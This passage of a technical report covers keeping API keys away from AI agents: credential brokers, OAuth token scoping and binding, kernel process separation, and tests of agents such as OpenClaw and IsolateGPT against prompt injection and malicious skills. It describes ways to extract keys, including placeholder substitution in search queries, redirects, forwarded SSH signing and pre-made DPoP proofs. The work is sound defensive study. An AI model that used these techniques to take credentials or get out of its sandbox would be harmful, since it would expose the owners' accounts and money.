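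NVIDIA's technical documentation, *Providers*, resolves most of the conflict. The environment variables exist but contain placeholders. The gateway, a component outside the sandbox, holds the real values, and a proxy substitutes them as requests leave.

| Credential | What the sandbox holds | Where OpenShell uses the real value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed key for a web service | A placeholder | In the proxy, as the request leaves |
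| Key for the language model, through OpenShell's own route | Nothing, or any dummy text | In a router outside the sandbox |
| Short-lived access token | A placeholder | In the proxy |
| Secrets that obtain new access tokens | Nothing | In the gateway |
| Amazon cloud keys | Placeholders | In the proxy, which signs each request again |
| Password sent over a protocol other than HTTP, as many databases require | A placeholder that the proxy can't replace | Nowhere |

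The last row is a gap because an agent that needs a database password will probably get it in some other way, perhaps as plain text in the sandbox. The separate route for the model also doesn't cover code in the sandbox that calls an outside model service directly. NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* explains that only the network rules apply to those calls.

For the other keys, the proxy checks that the network policy permits the program to reach the destination and that the credential's own settings include that host, port and path. Sending a GitHub placeholder to an unrelated upload site causes an error, even if the network policy permits the sandbox to use that site.

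This second check is recent. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Providers v2* listed it as a planned feature and stated that a credential's endpoints did not yet restrict which requests could receive that credential. Under those rules, a script could apparently have sent the GitHub placeholder to any permitted site, and the site's operator would have received the key. Owners of older installations should therefore check their version.

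### Corvic's tests of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their own company, with 16 probes in September 2026. They ran Python code inside the product's sandbox, as a level 2 attacker would. The sandbox had access to GitHub in one experiment and to FRED, an economic data service, in the other.

The code searched 20 environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files, and the headers of a request it was about to send. It then contacted echo services, which return whatever they receive, and OpenAI's API, to see whether the broker would attach a key to a request for the wrong site. It also tried two cloud metadata addresses. Every probe gave the result the team had specified in advance. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded although the code never had the key. The echo services returned no key, OpenAI replied that the request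 had no credentials, and the metadata addresses did not respond.

The FRED connection never worked because the broker was set to put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned an error for a missing key. Kenney and colleagues report this as a functional failure with a secure outcome, since nothing leaked.

It also weakens the evidence from that experiment. They explain that the negative probes must be paired with a successful authenticated call, because a sandbox with no network access would also pass the probes. The FRED experiment had no successful call, and its echo services would have returned no key even if the broker never attached one to any request. Only the GitHub experiment shows the broker attaching a key in the right place and withholding it elsewhere.

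The probes did not cover chains of redirects, tampering with the system that translates host names into network addresses, interception of renewed access tokens, browser tools, or a permitted service that has been compromised. They also did not test misuse. On a scale up to 25, the team's own judgment of the risk falls from 20 to 4 for finding a credential in the running sandbox, but only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions.

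### Failures inside the broker

A broker has to recognize its callers, and whatever identifies a session becomes a credential too. Pluto Security found such a credential in the environment variables of its Managed Agents sandbox, where any process could read it. It was a signed token for the proxy that carries the sandbox's outgoing traffic. The proxy refused the token when the testers presented it from a different container, probably because the proxy also checks the caller's network identity. A stolen copy would therefore be of little use elsewhere, but malicious code in the same sandbox could use the token freely. The token also listed every host the sandbox could reach, including one the testers had chosen and six Anthropic had added, which would help an attacker decide where to send stolen data. Short-lived tokens would limit how long a stolen copy works.

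A redirect, which is a response that directs the sender to repeat a request at another address, can get past a check on the destination. Suppose the payments service has an old page that redirects to any address given in the link. A request for that page goes to the right host, so a broker that checks only hosts attaches the key. If the link contains the address of an attacker's server and the broker follows the redirect with the key still attached, the attacker receives the key. The broker can prevent this by checking the new address as it would for a new request, or by returning the redirect to the agent, whose next request must pass the same checks. A rule that allows only the refund path would also have blocked the first request.

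#### Secrets in replies

Services sometimes include the request's headers in an error message or a debugging page. If the broker passes that reply on unchanged, the key enters the model's context. Docker's proxy checks for this when it uses custom secrets, which are keys that a developer registers for particular hosts. After inserting one, the proxy searches the reply for the key in its original form and in three common encodings. It also rejects partial replies, because they might deliver a key in pieces. Docker warns that this can't catch everything, because a service might split the key between two fields, and the proxy doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way connections.

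NVIDIA's OpenShell proxy does not alter the content of replies. In requests, it can replace placeholders with secrets in the headers, the web address and, if the owner turns this on, the body. Docker substitutes custom secrets only in chosen headers.

If the proxy replaces a placeholder in any value of the address, as the documentation suggests, a script may be able to extract a key easily by searching for the placeholder on a permitted service. The proxy would replace the placeholder with the real key, and the results page would display the key in its message that nothing matched. If the proxy replaces placeholders in the request body, a script might save the key in a comment and read it back later. None of the tests described above covered these attacks. A broker can prevent them by substituting a key only where the service expects one.

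#### Calls that create new credentials

Some services have a call that creates a new key or access token and returns it in the reply. An agent with permission to make that call can obtain a working credential without seeing the one the broker holds. Searching the reply for the broker's stored key won't detect the new credential, which may also outlast the session and keep working after the owner has replaced the original.

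Signing in through OAuth, a common protocol for issuing access tokens, involves a call that returns those tokens. Docker's proxy normally handles the exchange and gives the sandbox dummy values, but a setting called "passthrough" sends the real tokens into the sandbox. OpenShell makes such calls from its gateway and keeps the secrets they need there. For Amazon's cloud, the gateway requests three temporary credentials and gives the sandbox placeholders for them. This would not help if the agent's permissions were broad enough for it to request its own temporary credentials from Amazon, because Amazon would return them in an ordinary reply.

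The remedy is to leave such calls off the list of permitted paths, or to give the broker a key that can't make them. The shop's agent needs only the call that issues refunds. The list is harder to write for a general-purpose coding agent, because someone has to find every call in a large API that returns a usable secret.

#### One component with every key

An attacker who takes over the broker gets every key in it. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorized access to secrets its users had stored for their applications, and advised those affected to replace them. Kenney and colleagues point out that the disclosure doesn't show that anyone copied or used every secret. But the owners had to treat them all as exposed.

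A broker also has to decrypt traffic to replace the placeholders in it. Pluto Security found that the outgoing proxy in Managed Agents decrypts and re-encrypts everything, so whoever controls the proxy can read the customer data passing through it as well as the keys.

The programs that supply a broker with keys need the same protection. Docker's proxy can run a program on the developer's machine to fetch a key when it needs one. If the sandbox can write to the program's folder, a malicious script can replace the program, and the proxy will run the replacement outside the sandbox. Docker tells developers to keep these programs, and any code or settings they load, out of folders that the sandbox can change.

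A broker can also attach the wrong person's key while working as designed. hi120ki found that everyone with API access to a workspace in Managed Agents could use every vault in that workspace. For example, Bob could start a session with Alice's vault, and the agent would then read and change her documents with her permissions. Bob wouldn't need a prompt injection or a copy of her token. The broker is a confused deputy here, because it checks whether the session may use the vault but not whether Bob may use Alice's credentials. As a remedy, hi120ki published a separate sign-in page where users can register only their own credentials. The system selects the signed-in user's vault, and only administrators can use Anthropic's console.

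## Making a copied credential worth less

Brokers can fail, and some tokens have to pass through the harness anyway, such as the one that identifies its session to the broker. The damage a thief can do with a copied credential then depends on what it permits, which services accept it, how long it works, and whether using it also requires a private key that the thief doesn't have.

### Scope, audience, lifetime and binding

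A token's *scope* is the set of actions it permits, such as creating refunds but not reading card details. Its *audience* is the services that should accept it, and its *lifetime* ends at a fixed expiry time. *Binding* ties the token to a private key, and the sender must prove it holds that key with each request. An ordinary API key often has a wide scope, no expiry time and no binding.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues point out in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that a request for several scopes at several services covers every scope at every service. Suppose the support agent needs to read mail and create refunds, and the mailbox and the payments service both use the scopes "read" and "write". A single token for both jobs would also let the agent send mail and read payment records. Two tokens, one to read at the mailbox and one to write at the payments service, would avoid this.

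These limits work only if the receiving service checks them. A token whose audience is "payments service" still works on the mailbox if the mailbox doesn't check the audience. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires tool servers to reject any token that was not issued for them. However, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) calls audience restrictions prohibitively cumbersome in many deployments.

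Scopes also tend to grow during long jobs. When a tool server refuses a request because the token's scope is too narrow, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells the client to request a new token with the missing scopes and all those it requested before. This saves the user from approving the same permissions repeatedly, but a token copied late in a session may permit much more than one copied at the start.

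### Trading a token for a narrower one

An agent that works all day needs lasting proof of whom it works for, but it needs the authority to issue a single refund for only a few seconds. Token exchange lets a program trade a long-lived token for a short-lived one.

Suppose Maria, who works at the shop, starts the agent in the morning, and the harness receives a token that identifies her and lasts eight hours. To refund the kettle, the harness sends this token to a server that runs the refund tool. The tool server sends the token and proof of its own identity to an *authorization server*, which issues tokens, and asks for a new token that permits refunds at the payments service. The authorization server checks Maria's token, the tool server's identity and its own rules, then issues the new token. In Jones and colleagues' main example, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

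The new token can represent Maria in two ways. With *impersonation*, it names only her, and the payments service can't distinguish the agent's refund from one she made herself. With *delegation*, it also names the agent as the *actor*, so the payments service can log that the agent made the refund on her behalf. To get a delegation token, the tool server normally has to send a second token that identifies the agent.

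A delegated token can also list earlier actors, such as an agent that read the complaint and passed the job on. But the standard requires services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to grant access. A payments service that follows it therefore can't refuse a refund just because an agent that reads strangers' email was involved earlier.

Even with token exchange, Maria's eight-hour token is still the more valuable one to steal. The exchange doesn't use it up, so a thief with a copy could trade it for one 60-second token after another until it expires. Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token can do this if the authorization server doesn't authenticate its callers. If it does, the thief also needs the tool server's own credential. Cancelling Maria's token may not cancel tokens that the server has already issued in exchange for it. This hardly matters for a 60-second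 token, but another example in the standard returns a one-hour token.

### Tokens that need a signature

Even a 60-second token is a bearer credential until it expires. A *sender-constrained token* works only together with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. DPoP, the method that Fett and colleagues define, adds this proof to ordinary web requests in four steps:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
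2. It asks the authorization server for a token and includes the public key in a message signed with the private key. The server binds the token to that public key.
3. For each later request, the software signs a new message, called a *proof*. This covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token.
4. The receiving service checks the signature, checks that the key matches the token, and checks that the proof matches the request.

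A thief who finds only the token in a log can't complete the third step, so the service refuses the request. If the log also contains a proof, the thief can try resending it with the same method and address. Services must therefore accept each proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes, and can also reject identifiers they have already received.

The second check is important for refunds because the proof does not cover the body of the request, which contains the order number and the amount. Every refund request goes to the same URL, so a thief with the token and one recent proof could request a refund on another order, for any amount up to $500, unless the service has a record of already accepting that proof.

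*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how to bind tokens at a lower level, using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In *mutual TLS*, the agent's software presents a certificate when it opens the connection and proves that it holds the matching private key. The receiving service then checks that the token belongs to that certificate, so here, too, a thief cannot use the token alone. The software sends no separate proof that could be found in a log, and the encrypted connection also protects the body of the request.

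Mutual TLS is awkward to combine with a broker that decrypts traffic. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the broker, so the broker needs the private key to open a second connection to the service. With DPoP, the broker also needs the private key, because it has to make the proof. An agent that holds only a placeholder can't compute the hash of the real token that the proof requires.

WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) says DPoP makes token theft "a non-event", which is fair if the thief has only the token. But if the private key is in a file or in the harness's memory, an attacker at level 2 who runs code in the harness can copy both.

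### Keys that hardware uses but does not export

Several kinds of hardware can create a private key and sign with it without ever releasing it:

- A *trusted platform module* (TPM) is a chip, or a protected part of the processor, that belongs to one computer.
- A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device, usually in a data centre, that can serve many programs.
- A *security key* is a small device that a person plugs into a computer and usually touches to approve a signature.
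- A *cloud key service* typically keeps keys in the provider's HSMs and signs in response to API calls.

Software sends one of these devices some data and gets a signature back, so access to the device still has to be controlled. A script in the sandbox can't use the machine's TPM unless the sandbox gives it access. A cloud key service signs for any caller with the right permission. If that permission comes from a bearer token in an environment variable, a thief who copies the token may be able to request signatures from anywhere until it expires.

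Requiring a touch for every signature makes it much harder to use the device unnoticed, but nobody is there to touch it when the shop's agent works overnight. Most security keys also have no screen to show what the signature will authorize.

#### SSH agent forwarding

SSH agent forwarding has had this weakness for decades. Suppose a developer connects from her laptop to a build machine, then needs to download code to it from a second server. Her private key is on the laptop, perhaps in a security key. She turns on forwarding, which lets programs on the build machine send signing requests to the laptop through her connection. When the second server requires proof of identity, a program on the laptop signs the request and sends back the signature, so the key never leaves the laptop.

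An attacker who controls her account or the administrator account on the build machine can send signing requests too, and can use each signature to log in to any server that accepts her key. The attacker can't request more signatures once she disconnects, but logins that are already open may continue. On a server where her account controls its own list of accepted keys, the attacker can also add a new key and use it to log in after she disconnects, without ever having copied hers.

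The Docker sandboxes described earlier can forward signing requests in the same way, so an injected instruction to run an SSH command may be enough to start such an attack. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, can ask the developer to confirm each use of a key, or it can restrict the key to named servers. Neither measure limits what the attacker can do after logging in to a permitted server.

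#### Proofs made in advance

A DPoP key stored in hardware has the same weakness. Fett and colleagues explain that an attacker who runs code in the client can't export the key but can use it to make new proofs for as long as the client is online. The attacker can then send the proofs and the token from another machine.

An attacker who can request signatures can also prepare for losing access by creating proofs with future times and sending them elsewhere. Each proof contains the hash of one token, so the proofs stop working when that token expires. A service can shorten this period further by requiring each proof to include a recent *nonce*, an unpredictable value that the service chooses.

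An attacker with temporary access can make it last longer by obtaining new tokens bound to the attacker's own key. Fett and colleagues describe this for applications that run in a browser, where the attacker's code can start a new sign-in without the user noticing. These tokens work even when the victim's client is offline. An authorization server could block this attack on the shop's agent by issuing the agent's tokens only to a key that the shop registered in advance.

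### How long a thief has

If a thief copies the support agent's credential at a random moment before it expires and nobody notices, the thief can use it from another machine for half of its lifetime, on average. The table uses invented but plausible lifetimes, including 30 days for the refresh token.

| What the thief copies | Average time it works | Longest time it works |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-day key | 45 days | 90 days |
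| A 10-minute token | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| A 10-minute token and the refresh token stored beside it | 15 days | 30 days |
| A 10-minute sender-constrained token, with its key in hardware | None | None |

The third row shows how easily a short lifetime can lose its value. The thief ignores the 10-minute limit and keeps requesting new tokens. (If the authorization server also requires the agent to authenticate for each renewal, the thief needs that credential too, but it may well be in the same file.)

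*Refresh-token rotation* reduces this risk. The authorization server issues a new refresh token at each renewal and stops accepting the old one. If the thief renews first, the agent presents the old refresh token when its own token expires, within 10 minutes. The server detects the reuse and can cancel the whole series. The thief may have obtained one last 10-minute token just before the cancellation, so the theft lasts about 20 minutes at most. But if the agent is idle overnight, the theft can go undetected until morning.

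The result in the fourth row changes if the attacker can run code in the harness. The attacker can then obtain signatures for as long as that access lasts, and proofs made in advance can work for up to 10 minutes afterwards if the service doesn't use nonces. Short lifetimes don't keep this attacker out either, because the attacker can copy all 144 tokens that the harness receives in a day. Short lifetimes work much better against old copies in places like logs, saved memory and code repositories, because the token has usually expired before anybody finds it.

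A credential's lifetime also doesn't limit how much a thief can do per minute. Suppose the shop checks its refunds every morning. A thief who uses the 90-day key to issue one $500 refund a minute for 24 hours would take $720,000. With a 10-minute token, the thief would take at most $5,000 at that rate, but $3 million at ten refunds a second. If the payments service enforced a daily limit of $2,000, the first day's loss would be at most $2,000 in each case. The limit would also cap losses from misuse through the agent, which short lifetimes and hardware keys do little to prevent.

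### Where agent-identity standards stand

The current version of the Model Context Protocol, released in July 2026, includes several of these limits. Clients must name the intended tool server when they request a token. Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens and must rotate refresh tokens for programs that have no credential of their own.

The Model Context Protocol also forbids *token passthrough*, in which a tool server forwards a client's token to another service. Suppose the shop's agent connects to a tool server that looks up orders in a separate warehouse system. If the tool server forwarded the agent's token, the warehouse system would have to accept that token too, and a thief who copied it from the harness could use it to access the warehouse system directly. Under the protocol's rule, the tool server must instead use a separate token issued by the warehouse's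 own authorization server. The tool server acts as a broker for this second token, which the harness never needs.

These rules have large gaps. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, and the rules apply to servers reached over the web. Local tool servers that communicate through standard input and output are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead, where the planner's code may find them. Remote servers that use authorization still receive ordinary bearer tokens.

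In August 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers published a roadmap that lists finalizing DPoP as future work. They also plan to adopt token exchange and *workload identity federation*, in which the platform that runs an agent issues it a short-lived signed token as proof of identity, so nobody has to store a permanent key. In the protocol's more detailed roadmap, they acknowledge that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens".

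The missing pieces mostly just need to be adopted. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) examines six changes to authorization in the July version and finds no fundamentally new concepts among them. One change requires clients to check which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies the server. This helps stop a malicious server from tricking the client into handing over a token that an honest server issued. Tabata also expects refresh tokens to be particularly important for agents, because agents often keep working long after the user has left. The shop would then be in the third row of the table unless it also used rotation or binding.

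The US government's work is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describe a possible NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The draft consists mostly of questions, including how to issue and revoke agents' keys and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The project would begin with agents inside organizations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. Comments closed in April. According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper received over 600 formal responses, and a session on the feedback and NIST's next steps is scheduled for 10 November 2026.

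### Services that accept only static keys

Many services issue an API key on a settings page and accept no other credential. If the shop's payments company is one of them, the shop can't add an expiry time or a binding to the key, because only the payments company could check them.

The shop can still apply these limits between the harness and a broker. The harness gets a 10-minute token that only the broker accepts, preferably bound to a private key. A copied token expires within 10 minutes, but anyone who copies the static key from the broker can use it until the shop replaces it.

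Replacing the key every week instead of every 90 days would cut the average exposure from 45 days to three and a half. The shop has to delete the old key each time it creates a new one. A separate key for each agent lets the shop cancel one without stopping the others. Some services also accept a key only from chosen network addresses. If the shop lists only the broker's address, a stolen copy won't work from the thief's own machine, but it will still work for an attacker who can send requests through the broker's network.

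For databases that accept only passwords, a better solution is a temporary account, which some vaults can create for each session, with its own password and permissions, and delete afterwards. This is useful with sandboxes such as OpenShell, whose proxy can't replace a placeholder with the real password in most database connections. The sandbox still holds a real password, but a copy stops working when the vault deletes the account.

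## Separate processes on one machine

A broker can hide a key from the planner only if the planner's code can't read the broker's memory or files. The shop's broker ran on its own machine, but many brokers, including the CapSeal prototype, run on the same machine as the agent, so the operating system has to block that access.

### What the kernel keeps apart

A running program is a *process*, and the kernel gives each process its own *address space*. The same memory address in two processes refers to different physical memory, so a script can't read the broker's key by guessing its address. Each process also runs under a user account, which the kernel uses to decide which files the process may open and which other processes it may control. An ordinary account can control only its own processes, while the administrator account can control all of them.

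A process can also give up rights that its account has. *Seccomp*, a feature of Linux, limits which *system calls* (requests to the kernel, such as opening a file) a process can make. A seccomp filter can't read the file name in a request, so it can block opening all files but can't block the key file while allowing a log. Landlock, another Linux feature, can restrict access by folder. A process lists the folders it may read or change and the network ports it may use, and the kernel then enforces the list on that process and every process it starts (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). This doesn't require an administrator, and nothing can remove the restrictions afterwards. A harness can therefore restrict a script before running it.

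Landlock has gaps that matter for keys. It doesn't cover files the process opened before the restrictions took effect. Its network rules specify a port but not a host, so a script allowed to use the usual port for encrypted web traffic can reach an attacker's server as easily as the payments service. Older kernels support fewer restrictions. Salaün's example code drops whatever the kernel doesn't support, and if Landlock is missing, it prints a warning and continues without any restrictions. That is sensible for an ordinary application, but a harness that relies on Landlock to protect a key should refuse to start.

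### A broker under the agent's own account

If a developer starts the broker and the harness from the same terminal, the broker, the harness and any scripts the harness runs have separate address spaces but share a user account. A malicious script then has several ways to reach or use the key.

| What the script can try | What can stop it without a second account |
|---|---|
| Read the file that the broker loads the key from | Landlock rules on the script that leave out that file |
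| Attach to the broker as a debugger and read its memory | The restricted mode of Yama, a Linux security module, or a "non-dumpable" flag that the broker sets on itself |
| Read the environment variables that the broker started with | The non-dumpable flag |
| Replace the broker's program or settings and wait for a restart | Landlock rules that make those files read-only |
| Connect to the broker and request a refund | Landlock rules, on kernels that support version 9 or later |

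Yama's restricted mode, which Ubuntu turns on by default, lets an ordinary process debug only the processes it started. This mode doesn't hide environment variables, so a key stored in one is still readable. Landlock also stops a restricted script from debugging processes outside its own restrictions, and since version 6 it can stop the script from sending them signals, such as one that would shut down the broker.

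These settings can work, but the harness has to apply them to every script and helper program, and any it misses can still read the key file. If the broker instead runs under its own account and its files have the right permissions, the kernel refuses the first four attempts, even from a script that nobody restricted. The permissions on the broker's socket can stop the fifth.

### Building the boundary

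For the shop's support agent, the arrangement takes five steps:

1. The shop creates three accounts, for the broker, the harness and the scripts that open attachments. Only the broker's account can read the key file. The administrator owns the broker's program and settings, so the other accounts can't replace them.
2. The broker opens a *Unix domain socket*, which connects processes on one machine and usually appears as a file. According to the Linux manual page *unix(7)*, connecting requires write permission on that file, and the shop gives this to the harness's account only. Linux also has "abstract" sockets that have no file and ignore permissions, so the broker shouldn't use one.
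3. When the harness connects, the broker asks the kernel for the process, user and group numbers at the other end. An ordinary process can't claim another account's number, and there is no session token for a script to steal.
4. The harness sends a short message with a request type, an order number and an amount. The message has no field for a web address, a header or a file name. The broker checks the values and builds the web request itself.
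5. The broker returns only the result. It never reads a file that the harness or a script can change. If requests went through a shared folder instead, a script could wait until the broker had checked a $40 refund and then change the amount to $400.

The kernel reports which process opened the connection, but a different process may be using it now. A process can inherit open connections from its parent or receive one from another process. The harness must therefore prevent the scripts it starts from inheriting its connection to the broker. The process ID is also weak evidence of which program is calling, because the kernel reuses IDs.

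The harness can check the broker's identity in the same way, but the kernel reports the account that the broker had when it began listening, a detail that Tikhonov (2023) proposed adding to the manual. If the broker began listening as administrator and then switched to its own account, the harness gets the administrator's account. Programs written for BSD systems often use a similar call, *getpeereid(3)*, which returns the user and group but no process number.

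In principle, a broker could log in to a database with the real password and then pass the open connection to the harness. This would help with databases whose passwords a web proxy can't insert. If the connection is encrypted, the broker would also have to pass the session keys. The harness could then do anything the database account permits.

### How OpenSSH divides its code

OpenSSH's login server has used this kind of separation for more than twenty years. The server needs administrator rights to check passwords, create terminals and use the private key that proves its identity. It also processes data from anyone who connects over the internet. Before the separation, a bug in the code that handled this data could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

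Provos, Friedl and Honeyman's *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003) splits the server into two processes for each connection. A *monitor* keeps the administrator rights, and an unprivileged child process handles all network traffic. Until the user logs in, the child runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty folder. After login, the monitor starts a new child with the user's rights.

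The child requests privileged operations in messages that begin with a length and a one-byte request type. At first, the monitor accepts only a request for encryption parameters and a request for a signature. Next, it accepts only a request to check a user name, then requests to check a password or other proof of identity. The monitor shuts down if it receives a request that isn't allowed at that stage. The private key never leaves the monitor. The child receives a signature for the current connection, and it can request only one before login.

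Provos and colleagues counted the lines of code on each side, including code from libraries:

| Code | Lines without privilege | Lines with privilege |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH itself | 10,360 | 3,403 |
| OpenSSL (cryptography) | 3,138 | 4,109 |
| zlib (compression) | 4,091 | 0 |
| S/Key (one-time passwords) | 0 | 879 |
| Total | 17,589 (67.7%) | 8,391 (32.3%) |

If bugs were spread evenly through the code, about two-thirds of them would not give an attacker administrator rights. Provos and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, but they also discuss five serious flaws, some discovered after they had built the separation, and conclude that it would have contained all of them. One was in zlib, so reviewing OpenSSH's own code could not have found it.

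Adding the separation to OpenSSH required about 3,000 new lines of code and edits to about 950 of the existing 44,000. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. OpenSSH has since made the separation mandatory.

An agent's broker can copy most of this design, but not how the monitor verifies requests. OpenSSH's monitor checks the password itself, so it doesn't rely on the child to report that a user has logged in. The shop's broker can check that an order exists and that the refund isn't larger than the price, but it can't check that the kettle arrived broken. It has to rely on the planner for the fact that matters most.

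### IsolateGPT's separate planners

The boundary described so far separates the broker from the whole planner. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) also divides the planner. It runs each third-party app, such as an email app or a cloud drive, in a separate process called a *spoke*, with its own language model instance and memory. A central process, the *hub*, receives the user's request, plans which apps are needed and starts their spokes. Seccomp filters limit the processes' system calls, and each app can contact only its own internet domain.

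If the email app needs a file from the cloud drive, ordinary code in its spoke requests file retrieval from the hub. The hub supplies the required message format and, with the user's permission, passes the request to the drive's spoke. The hub also compares the request with the plan it made from the user's original words and adds a warning if the request wasn't in the plan. Code can check dates and numbers, but free text could contain an injection, so the user must screen it. The user must also approve each irreversible action, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

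Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which a malicious instruction tried to make one app misuse another or steal data. They used GPT-4 and compared IsolateGPT with a similar system in which all the apps shared one context. Against the shared system, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning.

The user could still refuse the requests counted in the 7.6%, so it is not a success rate. But the researchers assumed, without testing real users, that users would refuse whenever they saw a warning. They also used a fixed list of attacks, and the earlier results on adaptive attacks suggest that a persistent attacker could trigger more permission requests.

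The warnings would help less at the shop, because the staff ask the agent to deal with complaints and the hub would treat refunds as part of that task. A refund for the working television would probably come without a warning. Someone would still have to approve it as an irreversible action, but the protection would depend on whether that person checked the order. IsolateGPT doesn't try to prevent attacks within one app, so it wouldn't cover a case where the same app read the email and issued the refund.

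Both systems completed the benchmark tasks equally well, but IsolateGPT was slower. For about three-quarters of the queries, the extra time was under 30%. Queries that needed one app took about 39 seconds instead of 32, and queries that needed several took about 65 instead of 30. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Nearly all the extra time in the tests with several apps came from more planning and memory lookups, which involve calls to the language model. OpenSSH's login times show that process boundaries themselves add little delay, so the extra time and money come from giving each app its own planner.

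### What popular agents still mix together

Several popular agents had much less separation than this in May 2026. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model to an untrusted user, tools to system calls, and the harness to the kernel. A real kernel has privileges that users' programs lack, but many of these agents gave the same privileges to all the code that handled the model's output, ran tools, managed memory and controlled file access.

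The team tested four open-source agents. OpenClaw is a general assistant that can run commands on its owner's machine. IronClaw is a similar agent designed for security, Nanobot is a deliberately small one, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container. The attacker either sent messages to the agent or supplied a malicious skill, and had up to three tries at each of 16 attacks. Monitoring software in the kernel recorded what the agents did.

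Two attacks targeted credentials, one by listing environment variables and the other by reading a secret from a file in the home folder. Both worked only against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. But all four agents revealed one user's secret to another user who asked for it, and all four sent an unsolicited message to a third person on the attacker's instructions. OpenClaw failed all 16 tests. IronClaw failed seven, but four of the other nine didn't apply to it because it lacked the features those attacks needed.

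A sandbox can protect the machine from the agent's tools without keeping users' data separate. None of the four agents isolated one tool's data from the next tool, so a malicious tool's output could influence every later step. If the shop's agent also didn't isolate its customers' data, one customer might be able to get another's address by asking for it. The shop could run each customer's session under a separate account so that the kernel blocks access to other customers' files. But if two customers' emails are in the same context, the kernel can't separate them because it treats them as one process's memory.

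The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. Pirch and colleagues repeated them on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models and concluded that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks. This is clearly true of IronClaw, whose results changed in only one test. But OpenClaw failed only five of the 16 tests with GPT-5.5, which refused many of the simple attacks. The team had a limited budget and didn't adapt the attacks to get past those refusals. IronClaw's protection against credential attacks is more dependable than refusals because those attacks failed with every model.

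### Which attackers this boundary stops

The table assumes that the shop has built the five-step arrangement correctly.

| Attacker | Can copy the payments key? | Can misuse it through the broker? |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, text | No | Yes, by persuading the model |
| Level 2, code in the sandbox | No, unless the broker or the kernel has an exploitable bug | Not directly, but its output can still persuade the model |
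| Level 2, code in the harness | No, unless the broker or the kernel has an exploitable bug | Yes, without the model |
| Level 3, host | Yes | Yes |
| Level 4, platform | Yes | Yes |

The false television complaint still works because the message it produces is well formed. An attacker who runs code in the harness can do more damage by requesting a refund on every order as fast as the broker accepts requests. The broker can limit the loss by rejecting duplicate refunds and capping the daily total.

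An attacker in the harness can also try to take over the broker by sending malformed messages that trigger a bug. A short, fixed message format leaves less code to attack. Writing the broker in a memory-safe language prevents many of the worst bugs, but not mistakes in the broker's rules. OpenSSH's monitor shuts down when it receives an invalid request. This works because each connection has its own monitor, so attackers disconnect only themselves. If the shop used one broker process for all its agents and copied this rule, a single malformed message could stop every refund. Running a separate broker process for each session would avoid this.

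The boundary protects nothing if the agent can become administrator. An agent that runs under a developer's account may be able to do this with `sudo`, which runs programs as administrator, if the account can use it without a password. Access to Docker's background service usually gives the same power. A process that restricts itself with Landlock normally also gives up the ability to gain privileges through programs like `sudo`, but this protects only against the scripts that the harness restricts.

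All three of the shop's accounts also rely on the same kernel. Provos and colleagues assume that its system calls are secure, but a script that exploits a flaw in one of them can move from level 2 to level 3 and read the key. A seccomp filter reduces the number of calls the script can attack, but it can't block the calls the script needs. Preventing the script from exploiting flaws in those calls to reach the key requires giving it a different kernel.

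## Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

Ordinary containers, the usual sandbox for code that an agent writes, share the host's kernel, as do the three accounts on the shop's machine. gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host's kernel. Firecracker and Kata Containers run the code in a virtual machine with its own kernel. Each makes it harder for a malicious script to get from level 2 to level 3, but none protects the payments key if it is in the sandbox with the script.

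### How a container works

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, list the Linux features that containers combine:

- *Namespaces* give the container its own process list, user accounts and network interfaces, so a script inside can't see a broker that runs outside.
- *Control groups* limit the memory, processor time and other resources that the container can use.
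- A *seccomp* filter limits its system calls.
- *Chroot* gives it a separate file tree, which hides the host's other files.

When a script in the container opens an attachment, the host's kernel handles the request, so a container has the same weakness as a separate account.

Agache and colleagues consider the seccomp filter the most important of these features for security, but a strict filter breaks programs. They cite research finding that a trivial program needs 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. Docker's default filter has to suit almost any program, and it always allows 361 system calls by Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count in *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026).

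### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two main parts, the *Sentry*, which handles system calls, and the *Gofer*, which handles files. When a script opens an attachment, the Sentry intercepts the system call and asks the Gofer for the file, and the Gofer reads it from the host.

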